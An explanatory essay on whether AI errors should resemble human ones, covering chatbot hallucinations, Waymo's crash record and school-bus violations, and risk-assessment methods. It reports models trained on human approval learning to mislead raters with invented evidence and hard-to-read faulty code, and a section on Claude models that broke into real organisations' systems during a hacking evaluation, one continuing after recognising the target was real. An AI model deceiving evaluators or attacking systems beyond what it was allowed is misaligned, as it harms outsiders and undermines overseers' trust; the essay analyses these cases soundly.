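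Training a model to sound human doesn't make its mistakes more human-like. It can apologise, joke and hesitate like a person and still miscount the letters in a short word, and a program with no personality could make more human-like mistakes than it does. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that a human manner leads users to expect human abilities.

### Falsehoods copied from people

Models learn some human errors from human writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular but false answer is that you may get arthritis. The best model of the time answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they were better at reproducing what people write.

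Those models are long out of date, and Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers have treated these human-like errors as defects to remove. Users also have trouble catching them, since someone who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis has no reason to question the same claim from a chatbot.

### Penalising strange mistakes

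Schneier and Sanders suggested penalising models more for mistakes that people find less intelligible. This could work where the trainers know the right answers. Fong and colleagues did something similar by penalising image classifiers more for mistakes on pictures that were easy for a human brain. Developers could do the same with exam questions by adding a penalty for missing one that nearly every student gets right. A model could avoid that penalty only by getting the easy questions right.

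However, much of a chatbot's work can't be checked against known correct answers, so the trainers rely on people to rate its answers. A model can then reduce its penalties by making its mistakes look more reasonable. Suppose raters notice 95% of absurd mistakes and 30% of plausible ones, and deduct one point for each mistake they notice. The model loses 0.95 points on average for an absurd mistake and 0.30 for a plausible one, so the training already favours plausible mistakes. Doubling the deduction for absurd mistakes raises their average penalty to 1.90 points and strengthens that preference.

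Wen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human approval can have this effect without anyone intending it. They gave people only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about a long text, or each of its solutions to programming problems. The training didn't make the models better at either task, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were hard to read. The models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may differ for current chatbots.

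More recent work describes how readers miss such errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Some questions were traps, including one about an AI and democracy summit in Brussels that never took place. Google's Gemini described the summit's topics and outcomes and supported them with credible references on related subjects. Another question asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter that didn't exist. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then gave a speculative list of changes UNESCO had made in the field. No evaluator reported a problem with that answer.

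The evaluators tended to rate answers higher when they were longer or had more references, even if the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which longer answers increased people's trust even when the answers were less accurate. They can't tell how much length or fluency contributed in their own study, because they didn't vary either one separately. All three evaluators belonged to the research team. If anything, that makes the errors they missed more striking, since they were academics who knew they were judging AI answers.

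Developers may also remove strange errors first because people report them. A reader of Schneier's blog observed that the more attention a type of mistake gets, the more effort goes into correcting it. A chatbot that recommends eating rocks makes the news, but users may never report a wrong date in a well-written summary. The remaining errors would then increasingly be ones that users don't notice.

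### When an odd error is safer

An odd error is safer than a plausible one if someone recognises it in time to stop it from doing harm. If a program misreads a prescription and enters a drug that doesn't exist, the pharmacist has nothing to dispense and will ask the doctor, but if it enters a real drug with a similar name, the patient may take it.

An odd error is easier to catch only if someone checks for it. A firm that pays receipts automatically will pay 4,700 for a receipt of 17 if its software misreads the amount that way. Even with a check, an odd error can do more harm than a plausible one if it is much larger. Suppose a bookkeeper misses one in a hundred receipts misread as 4,700 but nine in ten misread as 19. The 4,700 error then costs the firm an average of 46.83 each time the software makes it (0.01 × 4,683), while the 19 error costs 1.80 (0.9 × 2). The firm would be better off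 with software that made the plausible error, even though the bookkeeper would rarely catch it. Plausible errors are not always less harmful, however, since confusing two drugs with similar names can be as dangerous as any other error.

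## How have driverless cars been judged when they fail in ways drivers do not?

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to catch a mistake, however odd, before it does harm. American companies have to report their cars' crashes, and human drivers provide a baseline, so this is one of the few areas where anyone can compare an AI system's failures with people's on a large scale. Lawmakers have used human drivers to decide how safe the cars must be, but have not required the cars' mistakes to resemble those of drivers.

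### Legal standards

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on public roads only if the government is satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging safety. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Great Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars.

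The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of these principles, sets the minimum standard at that of careful and competent drivers. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It thinks expecting no collisions is unrealistic, and accepts that a machine's driving may "look and feel different" from a person's.

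Members of the public suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one, partly because small British trials won't produce enough data to test it. The draft instead describes how a car should behave, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One of its ten principles is that cars should be predictable and drive in a way other road users understand. This rules out some errors a human wouldn't make, such as stopping for no reason in a clear lane, but only because they surprise people nearby.

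International rules use a similar human benchmark. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which could come into force in early 2027, would require systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, uses such a driver's performance to work out which collisions a system should be able to avoid. It doesn't matter under either rule whether a person would also have had the remaining collisions.

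### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence on how driverless cars perform comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

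The table shows some of the kinds of crash in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo car:

| Kind of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
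| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and their crashes follow a different pattern. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of their injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. These figures include every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it, and in many of the front-to-rear collisions another driver hit the Waymo from behind.

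To work out the human rates, Waymo's researchers used police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common on busy central streets. They also allowed for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police:

estimated rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

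Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed papers.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted only the 22% where the answer was yes or maybe.

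Sixty-four of the crashes involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind 13 times and hit the other vehicle twice. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

The two analyses differ widely on some cities. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found a 3% higher rate for crashes of all kinds, based on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, they found a reduction of only 35%, based on 25 crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any city. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police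 reporting may explain the IIHS figure for San Francisco.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the human baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The rate in the IIHS study is 1.27, but that study covers a wider urban area and earlier years and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Even against the lower rate, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes, although that comparison rests on only about five of them, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

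Teoh and colleagues warn that the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people who could be injured. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The IIHS study also can't show much about deaths. Human drivers in the study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance (e^−1.1) of the same result over 50 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven more than five times as many miles, but the company still considers that too few for a separate comparison of deaths. A death can also have little to do with anything the car did. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's crashes, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo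 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off.

The IIHS study is independent of Waymo but relies on mileage that Waymo publishes and crash descriptions that the companies write. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he doesn't think the federal data are good enough to monitor a large expansion.

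### The attentive driver

Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That comparison shows whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes, but not whether the cars drive as well as a careful and competent person, the standard British law will require.

Waymo uses a more demanding comparison when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. It compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The comparison removes a machine's two most obvious advantages over people, that it doesn't drink or look away. But Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

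By Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average (0.67/3.77) to match its cars. That seems a lot to expect, since careless drivers also run into careful ones, but nobody has measured careful drivers' rate.

Critics quoted by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the baseline also includes old cars, and argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking. A study of claims by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, is partial evidence against this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

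### Passing school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. It opened an investigation in October 2025. In Austin, Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times by January 2026, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). One did so while a student was still in the road.

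Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping would set off again before the bus had finished signalling. The fault was in software shared by the whole fleet, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Every affected car received the update.

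The software updates don't seem to have solved the problem. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, after the updates, and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date of the fix.

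Few drivers seem likely to stop for a school bus and then drive past the children getting off. When a Waymo did this in Austin on 12 January 2026, human error contributed. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

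Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally in large numbers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that people in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district tried to reduce them, and that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Waymo may be right, but comparing total violations can't show this, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

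Waymo's violations are unusual in that they share a cause, so an inadequate fix can leave thousands of cars making the same error.

### A dragged pedestrian and a power cut

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the collision, so the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her along the road. Most drivers who had just hit someone would want to know where that person was before moving the car.

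Cruise ended its driverless service that month and recalled its fleet to change how the software responded after a collision. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. Cruise could not have defended itself with its average record, because its published figures were too limited for anyone outside the company to calculate a crash rate.

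A less violent failure occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out and Waymo's cars stalled in the streets. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in at once that the cars had to wait for answers. A human driver who hesitates at a dark junction causes a minor delay, but a city's drivers don't all depend on the same remote staff. Waymo then updated the fleet so that its cars would take account of a wider power failure.

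Average crash rates barely reflect these failures. None of the Austin school-bus violations that Waymo was responding to in January had caused a collision, so they added nothing to its injury figures. Those figures include a stalled car only if someone runs into it, and they would not include an ambulance stuck in the traffic behind it.

### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average safety record does not excuse careless driving or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. According to Infobae, he also thinks companies' safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

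Suppose human drivers in a city injure 900 people in cars and 100 pedestrians a year. A driverless fleet that injured 300 people in cars and 200 pedestrians would halve the total but double the number of injured pedestrians. Many people would think this unfair to pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars. The British draft principles would also count against the fleet, since they include avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users.

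Waymo's own figures show no such shift, at least for the groups it counts. Its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists fell by even more than its injury crashes overall. The IIHS study included too few crashes with cyclists to settle the question for them. Waymo had three where human drivers would have had about 2.5, so its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's figures cover more than five times the distance, but no outside group has confirmed them with a comparable number of miles.

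The objection about careless driving is harder to answer with statistics. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had run out from between cars, and the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked.

A careful driver might have hit her too, or might have seen the queue of parents' cars and slowed down earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about half as much at 12 mph as at 17. Whether the Waymo drove carefully enough depends on what it could see and how it responded, which a low injury rate in five cities doesn't show.

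The main reply to Koopman is that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. By Waymo's figures, there are about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead of its cars (3.77 − 0.67).

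This is a strong argument against taking all the cars off the road until they make no strange mistakes, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction. For example, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at certain times, and doing so would have sacrificed little of the general benefit. Waymo has accepted such limits elsewhere. In May 2026, it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities while it fixed how its cars handled construction sites.

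Someone who goes by averages would accept as evidence a large and lasting gap in injuries per mile between driverless cars and human drivers, measured on similar roads and checked by outsiders. They would have to reconsider if the gap disappeared as the cars spread to new cities, or if deaths did not follow the same pattern as injuries. Someone who shares Koopman's objection would also want to know, in individual cases, what a careful driver would have done, whether the company fixed the fault, and who was exposed to the risk. By that standard, the school-bus violations after the recall count heavily against Waymo, even though they hardly affect its average.

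Both sides need better data than American regulators now collect. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage, they could not tell whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

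## How can one decide whether a system's errors are acceptable?

Regulators can compare driverless cars with the records of millions of human drivers. A clinic or firm considering an AI system usually has no such records, but it still has to decide whether the system's errors are acceptable. Engineers and risk managers already have methods for judging other things that fail, and many of these methods also work for AI.

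One of these methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). People who know a process list the ways each step could go wrong, then rate each failure by its severity, how often it would occur and how easily someone would detect it. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes its use in radiotherapy, where it helps staff deal with risks before an incident happens. FMEA takes a lot of work and depends heavily on expert judgment.

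The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations record the harm a system's errors could cause and estimate how likely and how large each effect would be. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

Combining the two gives a procedure with six steps:

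1. Define the task, and work out what would happen without the system.
2. Estimate how often the system errs on that task, and how often the alternative does.
3. Grade the errors by the harm they would do, including the worst one that could plausibly happen.
4. Measure how many errors someone catches before they do harm.
5. Find out whether anyone can undo the harm, whether every copy of the system would make the same error, and who would suffer from it.
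6. Decide whether to use the system, restrict it or refuse it.

### The task and the alternative

"Answering patients' messages" is too broad a task to assess, because it covers both repeat prescriptions and chest pain. A clinic could instead assess how well a system drafts replies to requests for repeat prescriptions, for a nurse to check, by collecting a few hundred examples and counting the errors. The result would apply only to these requests, because a system that does well on one task can do badly on another that seems no harder.

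The alternative is whatever would happen if the clinic didn't use the system. A nurse might write the replies, perhaps at the end of a long shift, or patients might wait four days for an answer. The standard for the system should fall somewhere between an ideal nurse and the worst one. Britain chose the careful and competent driver as its legal standard for driverless cars, and the clinic has to make a similar choice.

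It also has to count the nurses' errors in the same way as the system's. Many managers will find that nobody has done this, and their own guesses may be far off. The insurance executives, for example, underestimated the disagreement among their underwriters by a factor of five.

### Grading the harm

An error count can mislead if it treats all errors alike. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented type of brace, to test whether the models would treat it as real.

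Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported claim, but only 65 (13%) contained one that could have changed a patient's treatment. The most common problem was a reference that the researchers couldn't verify. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of responses contained an unsupported claim, but only 10% to 16% contained one that could have affected treatment. A clinic that chose the model with the lowest rate of unsupported claims would mostly be choosing the one with the most verifiable references.

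Allaf and Ozcan designed the questions to provoke errors, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also set the severity grades themselves, and another orthodontist might reasonably grade the same errors differently. Under their rules, an invented treatment protocol counted as serious only if the response expressed no doubt about it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) grades an error's severity by how far the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how independently the system was acting, and whether anyone could detect the error before it did harm. These criteria are sensible, but an organisation that also measures detection separately should leave it out of the severity grade to avoid counting it twice.

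Many FMEAs score each error's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. A fatal error that is rare and fairly easy to catch might then score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a frequent spelling mistake that nobody notices scores 1 × 9 × 9 = 81. Staff who worked down the list from the highest score would fix the spelling first. To avoid this, they should review every error with a high severity score, even if its overall score is low.

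Grading thousands of errors by hand is slow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes using a language model to score each error from 0 to 10. This is faster, but the model may miss errors it would have made itself.

### Catching errors in time

A clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the system's drafts and counting how many the reviewers find at their normal pace. It can't learn this rate from the errors they report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It should measure the rates for obvious and subtle errors separately, because they can be very different.

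*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a large difference of this kind among AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents treated a tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value. The second figure probably overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Detection depended on how visible the fault was, not how serious. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but they also found missing steps in an AI system's moral reasoning harder to spot than contradictions.

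The share of errors caught also depends on the organisation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts failure mode and effects analysis to AI, includes human causes of failure such as automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's answer) and unclear rules about whom to tell when something looks wrong. A nurse who notices an odd dose but doesn't know whether she may overrule the software might let it through.

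Catching an error after it has caused harm helps only if someone can undo the harm. A firm can usually recover a mistaken payment, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.

An average error rate can also hide whom the errors affect. Suppose a system gets 1% of patients' requests wrong, and all the errors affect the 5% of patients who write in a second language. Those patients face an error rate of 20%. If forty clinics use the same software, second-language patients will have the same trouble at all forty.

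### Two systems compared

Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases. System A makes 20 errors, all of kinds people also make, and reviewers miss 14 of them because they look plausible. System B makes 30 odd errors, and reviewers miss only 6.

| Per 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 30 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 6 | 24 |
| Errors that escape | 14 | 6 |
| Harm if every escaped error does 1 unit | 14 | 6 |
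| Harm if B's escaped errors do 5 units each | 14 | 30 |

If every escaped error does equal harm, B is better, even though it makes 50% more errors overall. If each of B's escaped errors does five times as much harm as one of A's, B is worse. The two systems do equal harm when each of B's escaped errors does about 2.3 times (14/6) as much harm as one of A's.

Someone who chose the system with more human-like errors would pick A in both cases and be right in only one. Resemblance to human error matters only through its effect on the numbers in the table. Here it makes A's errors harder to catch, though it could have made them easier to catch if reviewers had known where to look for human mistakes. A clinic that has measured its catch rates and graded the harm doesn't need to ask whether the errors look human.

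B's advantage also depends on easy, reliable review. If all escaped errors do equal harm and correcting a caught error is as bad as c units of harm, A's total is 14 + 6c and B's is 6 + 24c. Even then, B is better only if c is below about 0.44. If the clinic later decides the system is good enough to run without review, all the errors escape, and B does 30 units of harm compared with A's 20.

The table could still omit rare disasters. Suppose one in 1,000 of B's escaped errors does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do 1 unit each. In the long run, B does about 66 units of harm per 1,000 cases, nearly five times as much as A. But a trial of 10,000 cases would include only about 60 escaped errors, so it would have a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of including no disasters. Most clinics that ran such a trial would conclude that B did 6 units of harm per 1,000 cases and was much better than A.

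### How much can testing rule out?

If a system passes every test, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. B's disasters occur in about one in 167,000 cases, so a clinic would need about 500,000 cases without a disaster to rule out a rate that high.

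Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether the absence of problems means that everything is all right.

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial participant had it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when further decisions depend on them. For example, a clinic that compared two systems by their upper bounds might reject the safer one because its developer had tested it less. Winkler and his colleagues recommend starting from what is already known about the likely failure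 rate, though with a new AI system that may be very little.

The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders notice only a share d of a system's failures, the bound rises to

p ≈ 3/(n · d)

If graders notice only 60% of failures, 300 tests with no observed failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, compared with 1% if graders notice every failure. Each test therefore provides weaker evidence when errors are plausible enough for graders to miss.

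The tests must also be independent, which 300 rewordings of one question are not. In Allaf and Ozcan's study, clinically serious errors clustered on the same questions whichever model was answering (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.07 for errors of any kind). The grading rules partly explain this, because most of the serious errors could occur only on questions with an invented element. Even so, for serious errors, the 500 responses were much closer to 100 independent tests than to 500.

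Odd errors cause more trouble when the tests don't resemble the real work. Suppose a firm tests receipt software on 3,000 receipts without an error, but none of them is in green ink, which the software always misreads. The upper bound on the error rate from this test is 0.1%. If 2% of the firm's real receipts are in green ink, the actual error rate is at least 2%, twenty times the bound.

A firm testing a new bookkeeper could also leave out receipts in green ink, but this would do little harm, because people who can read black ink can read green. The firm would know to include some stained and crumpled receipts, which are harder for people to read. When a system's errors follow an unfamiliar pattern, the tester doesn't know which omissions matter. The best protection is to draw the test cases at random from the real work. NIST asks for tests under conditions similar to those of actual use.

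Even then, some kinds of failure may not appear in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares the tester to a naturalist who wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 2,000 test sessions reveal 30 kinds of failure, ten of them only once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%.

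Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They keep checking the results and stop when these seem good enough, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They also extend it to tests that differ from real use, provided the developer knows how they differ, but the firm in the example didn't know about the green ink. The bound also covers only the chance of a new kind of failure, not its severity, which a developer can't grade before anyone has seen the failure.

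### Use, restriction or refusal

Under NIST's framework, an organisation should show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits. The organisation should also record the risks it can't measure. A system is then a good candidate for use if the errors that get past its checks do less harm than those of the alternative and the worst plausible error is tolerable.

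Between these limits, restricting how a system is used is often better than simply accepting or rejecting it. If a firm requires a second signature for any receipt above 500, a total misread as 4,700 leads to a query instead of a payment. Nobody has to predict why the software would misread the receipt for this to work. Similarly, the clinic could use its system only for the kinds of request it has tested, and keep a nurse reading the drafts.

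The case for refusing to use an AI system is strongest when a single error could do severe and irreversible harm, nobody would catch the error in time, and no feasible amount of testing could show that such errors are rare enough. Refusal also has a downside, because the alternative keeps making its own errors.

A decision about whether a system's errors are acceptable isn't permanent, because an update can change those errors enough that earlier tests no longer predict them well. NIST recommends testing regularly while a system is in operation.

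### When the error is one of conduct

The same procedure can help with errors of conduct, in which a system does something it should not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

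Each model reacted differently to signs that its targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four runs but did not stop, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be a real attack if the network was real. It then took ordinary features of the network as signs that someone had staged it, and did not reconsider in light of later evidence. Software it had released ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model also got into a real system but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

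Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. If the runs were independent, a review of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of finding none. But the low rate is not very reassuring, because the consequences were serious. In the worst case, a model obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The incidents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

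Mythos 5's reasoning looks very human. People who want to finish a job also look for reasons why a rule doesn't apply, and stop looking once they find one. This resemblance helps in choosing safeguards, because organisations already know not to leave such decisions to the person who wants to finish the job. They require someone else's approval or make the forbidden action impossible. Anthropic lists live monitoring and checks on internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

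But the resemblance doesn't make the error more acceptable. The affected companies suffered the same intrusion whether or not the reasoning was human-like. We sometimes excuse people who make honest mistakes, but a security tester who noticed that a target might be real and attacked it anyway would have a weaker excuse than one who noticed nothing.

The error may also be less human than it looks. Anthropic thinks a human tester who had to go to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. If so, the model rationalised as a person might, but in a case where a person would probably have stopped. Its written reasoning also doesn't show that it had a human motive.

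Siddharth Pai, a technology consultant writing in the Financial Express, connects the incidents with an AI assistant that got a flight time wrong in the same confident tone it used for correct answers. In his view, both errors show that these systems cannot reliably tell when their confidence is justified. This fits Mythos 5 fairly well, but not Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued, or the research model, which corrected itself.

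In accident research terms, Mythos 5 made something like a mistake, because it acted on a false belief, while Opus 4.7 came closer to a violation. Correct information about the network might have stopped Mythos 5, but perhaps not Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and cautions that three uncontrolled cases don't show that newer models behave better. Anthropic was judging its own products, and was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

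### Errors that no user could foresee

When an error injures someone, a court may have to decide whether anyone was at fault. The legal site Lawfare sums up negligence as undue carelessness. To prove it, an injured person generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts limit liability to harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

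Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that AI tools that advise people, such as diagnostic programs, fit badly into this scheme. An onlooker can see that a driverless car has hit something, but a diagnostic program is useful because it finds patterns that doctors can't. If it suggests a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, she may have no sound basis for deciding whether to believe it.

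The doctor can foresee that a wrong diagnosis may injure a patient, but not which of the program's answers will be wrong. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to use the program, a court can't call it unreasonable to miss an error that no human could have detected. The alternative would be strict liability, which makes someone pay regardless of fault, but he doubts that courts would choose it. AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries while leaving more of the injured without compensation.

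Better explanations would help with some errors. Selbst describes a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because such patients had been treated sooner in the past. The program's design let the researchers see this link, and a doctor who saw it would know to overrule the program. If the program had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to overrule it.

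On this account, an odd error can leave the victim better off in court than a plausible one. A patient has a claim against a doctor who carelessly follows an obviously absurd recommendation, but may have no claim against anyone who used the program if the error looked like good medicine. This can change with experience, because once an error is well known, failing to check for it may become negligent. Selbst cites a hospital where staff learned over time how to work with a program that detects sepsis.

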